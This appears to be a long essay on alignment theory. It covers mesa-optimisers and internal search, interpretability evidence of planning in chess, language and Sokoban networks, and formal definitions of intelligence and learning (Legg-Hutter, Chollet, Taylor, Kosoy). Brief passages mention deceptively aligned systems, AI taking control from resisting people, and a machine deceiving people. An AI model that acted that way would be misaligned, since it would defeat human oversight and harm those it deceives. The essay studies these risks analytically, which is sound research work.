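A guided missile can have a simple model of the world that tracks where its target is, which a plant seems to lack. The missile probably calculates its steering from a formula rather than by comparing many possible courses, though Demski says he isn't sure about actual missiles. A missile that works this way has an objective, a world model and a way of reasoning from one to the other, but it isn't an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it doesn't search.

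A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game. Inside, it examines many possible moves and evaluates each one, which is selection. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way people know to build a powerful one. The search lets the program try moves on an imagined board and reject the blunders before it plays. How well this works depends on how accurate the imagined board is. Levine's pizza drone may have picked the best landing spot on its map, and so done well at selection, but done badly at control because the map was wrong.

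Selection and control can also be nested the other way around, with control inside selection. A search that chooses which option to test next can't recover the computing time it uses, so choosing what to test is itself a control problem.

Demski agrees that a chess program is clearly agent-like, but thinks that systems become agent-like somewhat earlier on the ladder, though he doesn't say exactly where. The missile is the best example for his view, because it makes no difference to the people it is chasing whether it calculates the next turn from a formula or compares a thousand turns and takes the best. He thinks search adds one particular kind of danger. A controller without internal selection might be severely misaligned, but it wouldn't be deceptively aligned, because that requires explicit planning. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

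### Represented objectives and learned heuristics

It can be hard to tell whether a system's objective is "explicitly represented". Flint's square-root program uses gradient descent and calculates only the slope of the quantity it minimises, never the quantity itself. Hubinger and colleagues use gradient descent as a standard example of an optimiser, so they must accept that calculating the slope is enough to represent the objective. By that standard, a thermostat's dial represents an objective at least as explicitly, and the thermostat doesn't count as an optimiser only because it doesn't search.

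If we read the condition too loosely, almost any system satisfies it. For example, an engineer could work out a utility function from the lookup-table robot's entries, even though the robot never uses one. A reasonable compromise is to require an internal quantity that is higher for options the system treats as better, and to require that altering this quantity changes the system's choice. Researchers can test for this, at least in small networks. Some cases remain borderline, such as a robot that compares only two plans.

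A more serious objection is that a system might do great harm without searching. A large network trained on a very wide range of situations could have learned to respond competently to most of the ones that matter, including how to write software or persuade a customer. A safety team that found no search in it would be wrong to conclude that it was safe. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. Their ultimate concern is optimisation toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

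One reply is that heuristics fail in situations unlike those that produced them, and that taking control from people who are resisting would be such a situation. This is a fair argument about extreme cases, but it gets weaker as training covers more of the world, because fewer situations then differ much from those in training. A second reply is that the definition was only meant to pick out systems with an inner alignment problem, which need their own remedy. That seems right, but then search is the foundational concept for only one part of alignment, and the rest needs some other concept.

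Hubinger and colleagues did make one checkable claim, that an ordinary network trained to play chess well without a hand-written tree search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Chess programs of the time used a hand-written search, with a learned network to guide it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a hand-written search. They removed the search and kept the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights and outputs a move after one pass. The network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

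The test puzzles were chosen so that simple rules of thumb wouldn't be enough to solve them. Of 900,000 puzzles, about 22,500 remained after removing the ones that a weaker network could solve and the ones that the chess network Leela couldn't. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A player who finds the first move by calculation must already have the rook move in mind.

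The main experiment tests whether the network does too. The team ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They then copied the internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this makes Leela's answer worse, the answer depended on information stored at that square. Replacing the activity on the destination square of the third move (h4 in the example) at the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest reduction from any of the other 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

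The information also travels in a direction that fits look-ahead, since one component of the network often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in this component to zero, one of about 1.5 million of its type, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could read the third move's destination from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy with random weights.

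This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though this behaviour varies a great deal with the position.

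A system can also run a search without acting on its result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the same tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or had worked but been overridden. Its subtitle states the finding, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". This makes it harder to predict a system's behaviour from the search inside it, because the search may be only one of several influences on the result.

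These experiments don't establish what Leela's look-ahead is for. Its developers trained this version to match the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so the look-ahead might serve to find moves that win, or moves that the earlier model's search would have favoured. The two coincide in any puzzle where that search found the win, just as doors and red things coincided in the training mazes.

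### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

A language model produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, nevertheless plans ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To see how it did this, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, used it to find "features" (patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts), and tested their conclusions by changing those features in the original model.

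Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the team inserted features for other final words, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making the change at other positions had no effect.

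The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Holding "rabbit" and "habit" ready is at least a short comparison of options. The target word is also a very temporary objective, since it guides the model only until the line is finished. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the model has goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

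*What's the plan?* (2026) tries to make these claims more exact by proposing that planning toward a word has two stages. In forward planning the model settles on the word, and in backward planning that choice shapes the words before it. The paper requires evidence of both stages, and reports it for 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It also separates implicit planning, which happens in a network's internal activity, from explicit planning, which the model writes out. A model that writes down several plans and picks one is searching, regardless of what happens in its activations. Whether that search is internal depends on whether we count the written notes as part of the system.

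*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found weaker evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 family of open models. Researchers could steer the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion weights, to a new rhyme, and the words before the rhyme changed as well. They then gave the altered words to an unsteered model. If those words had been preparing for the new rhyme, the model should have gone on to it, but in nearly 60% of cases it returned to the original rhyme. The paper notes that this figure is too high, because the test used only poems that the models had rhymed successfully, but still concludes that these models do little backward planning.

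*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at different positions. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal at the line break. For the smaller models, with up to 8 billion weights, the difference between the line break and later positions could have been zero. If planning appears with size, a safety team can't rule it out in a larger model because a small one lacks it. But the disagreement over small models may also come from the methods, since a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

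### Plans in Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of internal search comes from studies of neural networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their network plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. They trained a small classifier to predict from the network's activity, for each square, whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually connect boxes to targets,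 and one can watch the arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

They then changed the plan by hand in levels built with a short route and a long one. They added activity that represented "never" to squares on the short route and pointed the first step down the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. Changes to the plan for the agent's own movements in the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For box movements, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Interventions on box plans in the first layer worked less well, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

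The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show levels in which the arrows first trace an obvious but blocked route and then switch to a longer one that works. They also made the network stand still for five steps before acting, and its plans became more accurate over that time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had found that a network of this type sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. That network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead.

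Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the algorithm. The network stores its plan in path channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

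The network starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and the same small set of weights extends them square by square across the board. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. If a box has two workable routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the team removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network generates alternatives, rejects some and chooses between others, which is surely enough to count as search, even though it looks different from a chess program working through a list of moves.

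Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that it settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Both claims depend on treating the numbers in the path channels as a represented objective. The numbers resemble an objective in some respects, since targets make them positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network favours the higher number. However, they do not record the length of a path, even though training penalised the network 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, so the network establishes that path first. The team used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

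So the learned objective differs from the training objective, though harmlessly in this case, and from what an observer would infer. Someone who watched the network play would conclude that it prefers short routes, while someone who read only the path channels would conclude that it is indifferent to length. In one level with two equally good routes, the network goes down and then right because of a built-in bias between directions, and it isn't obvious whether to call this bias part of its objective or a flaw in its search. The interventions also don't show whether the network's objective is to put boxes on targets or on anything the colour of a target.

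## Intelligence as success across many environments

The Sokoban networks search, but they can only push boxes around a grid. In a theory of alignment that starts from intelligence, how a system works inside matters less than how many different environments it can succeed in. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this idea into an equation.

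### The sum over environments

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, and π is the agent's policy. Each μ gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every possible history. E contains all the environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, so one has to choose a reference machine, a particular universal computer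 on which all the programs run.

Legg and Hutter limit total reward so that an evaluator doesn't have to choose how far ahead to look when comparing early and late success. Without the limit, that choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another earns 0.2 for 80 cycles as it explores and 1 from then on. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. With the limit, each environment's reward schedule determines how much early success counts toward a fixed maximum total.

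The measure weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)) because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. The weight halves for every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because simpler environments have more weight, agents that make the simpler guess score higher on average.

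Suppose there are three environments, with complexities of 3, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns 1 in the third environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 1/32, or about 0.031. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three and scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.169. The generalist would still score higher if it earned only 0.12 in each. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

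The measure also ranks simple learning agents sensibly. In one environment, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will nearly always rest, while one that looks two rewards ahead will learn to climb and so score higher.

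### Choosing the reference machine

The main technical objection is that the ranking of agents depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, but even a few bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose the specialist's environment takes 1 bit to describe on another machine and the other two take 5 bits each. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.338, although neither agent has changed and no complexity has shifted by more than 4 bits.

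*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large this effect can be. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses the weights as its prior and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, it gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, which makes it nearly certain that any departure from some chosen policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then never tests this belief unless it expects very little reward from the policy itself. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI follows it and gets a third of the available reward, while an agent guessing at random would get half.

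Measured on an ordinary machine, a dogmatic AIXI can score as close to the minimum as one likes. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of weights. Ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in some does not avoid the problem, because Leike and Hutter prove that no such pairs exist. Whenever two policies differ in their results, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second.

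Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged the dependence. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They did not prove this, and their suggestion requires a way to decide which machines are simple. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the equilibrium he wanted does not exist. Another idea is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one. But someone must still choose the standard machine, and the limit on the program's length would have to be very tight. With only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, the rigged machine can keep AIXI following a policy until its expected reward falls to 0.001.

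*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. For measuring intelligence in general, the paper allows negative rewards and proposes a restriction on the machine. If one agent acts exactly as another would with rewards and punishments swapped, their scores should be equal and opposite. Swapping them makes no difference to an agent that ignores its rewards, so it has to score 0, and an agent that does nothing can't rank near the top. This removes one of the worst cases, though a symmetric machine could still favour chess if it gave equal weight to environments that reward losing at chess. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*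 (2023) offers some further mathematical support for symmetry, but grants that it is hard to find properties that would make a machine desirable in itself.

Other objections to the weights apply whichever machine is chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. The exact share depends on the machine, because the tiny weights of a great many complex environments add up. Still, 100 bits is only about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Describing a real kitchen would take far more, so the environments a safety team mostly cares about hardly affect the score.

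### Why nobody can compute the score

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, because confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can determine which of those programs will ever finish. Υ and AIXI are not computable either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as only asymptotically computable, which means that estimates can approach the true value, but no one can tell how close they are.

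Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter propose trying an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already used this kind of complexity to grade puzzles like those in IQ tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have higher values. These puzzles test only prediction, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

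### What a memorised answer is worth

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could score very high on their measure, and say they don't care how it works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter give a precise version of the example, an agent that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, a table covering 100 steps comes within 0.006 of AIXI's score. Even with only two possible observations per step, this table would have more than 10³⁰ entries, and nobody could work out what to put in them, but it exists as a mathematical object and scores near the top of the measure.

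Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) would rank it near the bottom. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (which he calls priors), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. If two systems begin with the same built-in knowledge and practise equally long on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill is only the product of intelligence, so a program with the answers to an IQ test written into it is not intelligent.

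Chollet gives the example of a table that stores situations together with good actions, and responds to a new situation by finding the most similar one stored. With unlimited training data, this table could master any video game. More data makes it more skilled, but no better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. He saw the same weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

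A lookup table that covers only chess scores poorly under both definitions. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learning, because an agent that takes longer to work out its environment earns less reward there. The definitions differ in how they treat what happened before the test. Legg and Hutter measure only how the agent performs once it enters an environment, so an agent that arrives with the answers isn't penalised. Chollet also takes into account everything that went into the system beforehand, so a system given a huge stock of answers is rated as less efficient at acquiring skill.

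*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. This is a good reason not to infer efficiency from a score, but the figure comes from comparing performance with monetary cost, while Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficiency in acquiring skills, the basis of Chollet's definition, a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

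Each definition captures something relevant to alignment that the other leaves out. A system that has memorised how to break into most computer networks is dangerous even if it learned inefficiently, and Legg and Hutter's measure comes closer to reflecting that danger. To cope with new defences, the system would need the ability Chollet describes. Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale, arguing that we can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses human tasks.

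### Intelligence without a goal

Neither definition describes a system's own goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, every agent has the same goal, which is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. A high score means that the agent can achieve many different things when rewarded for them, but it doesn't show what the agent would do in a setting with no reward signal, such as a kitchen.

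A low score doesn't mean a system is incapable, either. Leike and Hutter point out that it is just as hard to score very low as very high. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect reward maximiser into a perfect reward minimiser, which they call AIXI's "twin sister" and which gets the lowest score of all. In the example with three environments, a robot that skilfully avoided every reward would score 0, while a broken robot that earned 0.2 in each by accident would score about 0.056. The measure therefore does badly on the test of inclusion, because a very capable system that pursues something other than reward could rank below a broken one.

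The usual reason for separating goals from intelligence is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Flint's ball-carrying robot shows why many people find this plausible, since flipping one sign in its code reverses its goal and leaves it just as competent.

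The thesis matters because it means we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is good and then do it. But it only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely training is to produce each one. It also has exceptions. A system whose goal is to shut down as soon as possible won't stay intelligent for long, and a very small system can't hold a very complicated goal. The argument from Flint's robot applies only to systems whose goal is separate from the rest of the machinery, and a trained network may not be built that way.

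### What remains when intelligence is set aside

Jessica Taylor, an alignment theorist who has argued against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, objects to scoring intelligence by any fixed goal. For example, it would be silly to call a machine that turns everything into paperclips unintelligent because it makes so few staples. But a paperclip maker and a staple maker of equal ability would both seek energy, and both might end up harnessing the energy of stars. Energy is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for almost any final goal. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such goals. The words "tends to" allow an agent that uses good strategies to count as intelligent even if it has bad luck.

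She then proposes to fix an architecture, meaning a set of possible programs, find the programs in it that are equally intelligent, and see how their behaviour differs. The procedure asks whether a final goal describes that difference well only after these steps. A mouse's brain may not contain a utility function, and the procedure doesn't assume that it does.

Her simplest example has three states. From "start" an agent can go left or right, and it then stays where it is forever. The agent gives each state a value and moves to the state with the higher value. Each state's value must equal that of the best state the agent can reach next. Suppose "left" is worth 3 and "right" is worth 7. "Start" must then be worth 7, and the agent goes right. Lowering "right" to 2 gives another valid agent, which values "start" at 3 and goes left. Changing only "start" to 10 breaks the rule, so it doesn't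 give a valid agent. Only the values of the two end states are free, and together they look very much like a goal. In larger environments with loops, it is harder to say which values are free.

Taylor finds that goals and intelligence can't be fully separated even then. Very impatient agents neglect to gather energy, so they count as less intelligent. Other goals might make agents more intelligent. She imagines agents that believe in Newton's physics and want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. They would gain a power that similar agents with other goals would miss. She thinks an architecture in which no goal has such an advantage may exist, but would be hard to find.

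One objection to Taylor's definition is that the pursuit of energy and similar resources should be a theorem about intelligent agents, not part of what "intelligent" means. A system that solves very hard mathematical problems, one at a time, gathers no resources and so would hardly count as intelligent under the definition. Taylor answers this kind of case by saying that tasks with many steps matter more for intelligent agency, which is fair if the aim is to pick out dangerous systems. But the definition also makes it nearly tautological that intelligent agents gain power, which in many arguments about AI risk is a conclusion that has to be established. Taylor presents the definition as a rough proposal. It has no formula yet, and testing a system against it would require knowing which instrumental goals count and by how much.

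### One intelligence or many

All these proposals assume that "more intelligent" means something across very different systems. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about this assumption, often without noticing. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity measurable in any system, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common scale. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works very well on featureless ground but would work very badly in a forest. A realist would say that the ant and a person with a map solve the same problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that it is the observer who treats their problems as the same.

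The paper is a conceptual analysis of published work, not a survey of what researchers believe, and it allows for intermediate positions. Chollet is hard to classify because Oldenburg and colleagues use his benchmark, which combines many puzzles into one score, as an example of realism, yet he explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the two assumptions lead to different views of risk. Realists read steady improvement on many tasks as progress toward a system that surpasses people at everything, and look for alignment methods that would work for any such system. Pluralists read the same results as improvement on particular benchmarks. They worry about specific harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and want a separate remedy for each. If the pluralists are right, intelligence can't be the foundational concept. Oldenburg and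 colleagues concede that on the pluralist view any species that has survived might count as intelligent, and suggest that relational properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, would then be more useful than intelligence.

They tie the worry about mesa-optimisers too closely to realism. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by its search and its represented objective, which doesn't require a position on a universal scale, and the Sokoban networks come close to meeting that definition in one narrow game. Someone can also reject the scale and still fear a system that is good at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, because those three abilities might be enough to take control from people even if they have nothing else in common.

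## Learning as what separates an agent from an optimiser

In Legg and Hutter's framework nobody tells an agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to work that out to score well. Vanessa Kosoy treats this ability as the difference between an agent and other systems that optimise. In her review of Flint's essay, she writes that "agency = optimization + learning". An optimising system in Flint's sense steers one world toward a target, whereas an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing at the start which one it is in. The kitchen robot that opens cupboards until it finds the cup does this on a small scale, because the same policy delivers the cup in three different kitchens.

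Kosoy adds learning mainly to exclude risks that don't come from AI. If a theory of AI risk is about optimisation alone, she argues, it also has to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection. The same goes for runaway global warming and vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which a particle accelerator sets off an expanding bubble of more stable empty space. These risks need very different remedies, so a concept that groups them together doesn't help anyone look for remedies.

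Flint suggested that optimising systems form a useful intermediate class, broader than goal-directed agents but narrower than AI services as a whole. Kosoy replies that his only examples of optimising systems that aren't agents are trees, not AI systems. She agrees that people should worry about more than the systems they deliberately design as agents, because agency can arise in a powerful system without anyone designing it, and she thinks developers would find this hard to avoid.

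### Whether bacteria learn

Two of her three examples fit the argument well. A vacuum bubble expands in the same way whatever is in front of it. Melting ice can make a warming planet warm further, but if engineers shaded the planet, the warming process would not adapt to get around the shading.

Bacteria are harder to exclude. Suppose a patient carries a billion of them, and one in 100 million happens to resist a certain drug. The drug kills all but ten. If those ten double every half hour, there are a billion again in a little over 13 hours, and the same drug now kills almost none of them. A different drug would have left different survivors, so the population ends up suited to whichever drug it was exposed to, despite having no information about that drug in advance. By Kosoy's formula, this looks like optimisation plus learning.

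One answer is to treat learning as a matter of degree. The bacteria lost nearly the whole population to learn one fact, and they can't prepare for a drug that is still in trials. Another is to use the fuller definition Kosoy gives in an interview with Will Petillo, where she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to build long-term plans. She calls evolution a primitive brute-force algorithm that eventually produced a much more sophisticated one, the human brain. The fuller definition clearly excludes bacteria, but more because it requires sophisticated models and long-term plans than because it requires learning.

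### Regret in a room with two buttons

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what an algorithm can infer from data, and how quickly. It offers a way to measure degrees of learning. The regret of a policy π in an environment e is

R(π, e) = V*(e) − V(π, e)

where V(π, e) is the total reward the policy can expect in e, and V*(e) is the most that any policy could expect there, including one made specially for e. Regret is the reward lost by not having known from the start which environment one was in.

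Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each of 100 rounds. In world A only the left button gives a reward of 1, and in world B only the right one does. An agent that always presses left gets 100 in A and nothing in B, so its regret is 0 in A and 100 in B. An agent that tosses a coin every round averages 50 in either world. A learner presses left once, then stays with left if it got a reward and otherwise switches to right. It gets 100 in A and 99 in B, so its regret is at most 1.

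After 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret in B is still 1, while the regret of the agent that always presses left has grown to 10,000. In this sense, a policy learns a class of environments if its regret per round shrinks toward zero in every environment in the class. No policy can have zero total regret in both worlds, because the first press has to be a guess. If the learner tosses a coin for only the first press, its expected total regret is 0.5 in each world.

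This standard requires an agent to do well in every one of the environments, whereas expected utility averages over them by their prior probabilities. Kosoy defends the stricter standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. She argues that we live in only one universe, so a good average over many imagined ones doesn't assure us of a good result in ours. She also notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can design rockets, which suggests that some guarantee across environments is part of intelligence. The standard is also useful for assessing alignment plans that rely on an AI learning human values, because someone has to show that the AI would get enough information to learn them in a reasonable time.

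### What a fixed policy can do

A system can learn in this sense without anything inside it changing. "Press left, then follow the evidence" is a fixed rule, and a table with an entry for every possible history could store it. A neural network with frozen weights also learns in this sense if its actions depend on its observations in the right way, as a language model's might.

The difficult case for Kosoy is a policy that ignores what it observes. The kitchen robot that tears the whole row of cupboards off the wall scores 9 wherever the cup is. The best policy for any one of those kitchens opens a single door and also scores 9, so the destructive robot has zero regret in all three kitchens. It steers this class of worlds without learning which one it is in, because the same action works in all of them. Low regret is evidence of learning only when different worlds require different actions.

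Kosoy could reply that this robot would do badly if tested on a wider class of worlds, including kitchens where the cup is made of thin glass or the cupboards hold up the ceiling. That is a good reply about the robot's intelligence, but the robot is still just as dangerous in kitchens where force works.

Similarly, a computer worm with forty stored ways of breaking into machines could shut down many hospitals without learning anything. Defenders could then study a copy and close all forty holes, which would stop the worm. A worm that could learn would start looking for new ones. So a fixed but very broad policy can do as much damage as a learner, at least at first, but people can deal with it as they deal with other hazards that don't respond to countermeasures. This supports Kosoy's claim about remedies better than it supports using learning to decide which systems are dangerous, since the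 first attack might leave nobody able to respond.

### A button that may end all reward

Regret works poorly as a measure when mistakes are permanent. Suppose world A, where left gives a reward of 1 and right gives none, also had a red button. In one version, A1, pressing red ends all future reward, while in another, A2, it gives a reward of 2 every time. Over 100 rounds, an agent that knew which world it was in could get a total reward of 100 in A1 by always choosing left, and 200 in A2 by always pressing red.

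An agent that doesn't know which world it is in will press left and right for some number of rounds, t, before it first presses red. It observes the same things in both worlds during those rounds, so t is the same in both. In A1 it earns at most t, so its regret is at least 100 − t. In A2 it earns at most 1 instead of 2 in each of the first t rounds, so its regret is at least t. The two regrets therefore add up to at least 100. They are 0 and 100 if the agent never presses red, 100 and 0 if it presses red immediately, and 50 and 50 if it waits for 50 rounds. Picking t at random gives the same sum on average. With n rounds the sum is at least n, so in one of the two worlds the regret per round is at least a half however large n is, and no policy learns both worlds.

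If the red button in A1 gave no reward but did nothing else, an agent could find that out by pressing it once and losing one point. The button is a problem only because its effect is irreversible, which is why Kosoy calls such cases traps. She adds that other agents make traps more common because they have memories. A person may never again trust a machine that has deceived them.

An agent with a prior still has a definite best choice. If it gives A2 a probability of 0.6, pressing red at once is worth 120 on average and never pressing it is worth 100, so it presses, with a 40% chance of earning nothing. If it gives A2 a probability of 0.4, it never presses, so it never finds out whether it is in A2. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic AIXI is an extreme version of this second agent, because it believes that nearly everything it could try is a trap. Both agents' choices depend on their priors, and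 there is no guarantee that they will turn out well in the world the agent is actually in. In larger problems with traps, the best policy for a prior is also intractable to compute. Even approximating it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This is true even when the prior contains only a few hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

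Yet people survive in a world full of traps, and a reader's comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda* suggests how. People evolved a fear of cliff edges after many of their ancestors had fallen off. People also have theories that predict some traps in advance, such as nuclear war, and they look for safe tests, like poking an unfamiliar object with a stick. In the room with the buttons, a visible wire from the red button to the power supply would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. Learning about traps safely in this way works only if the world is regular enough for harmless observations to carry information about harmful actions.

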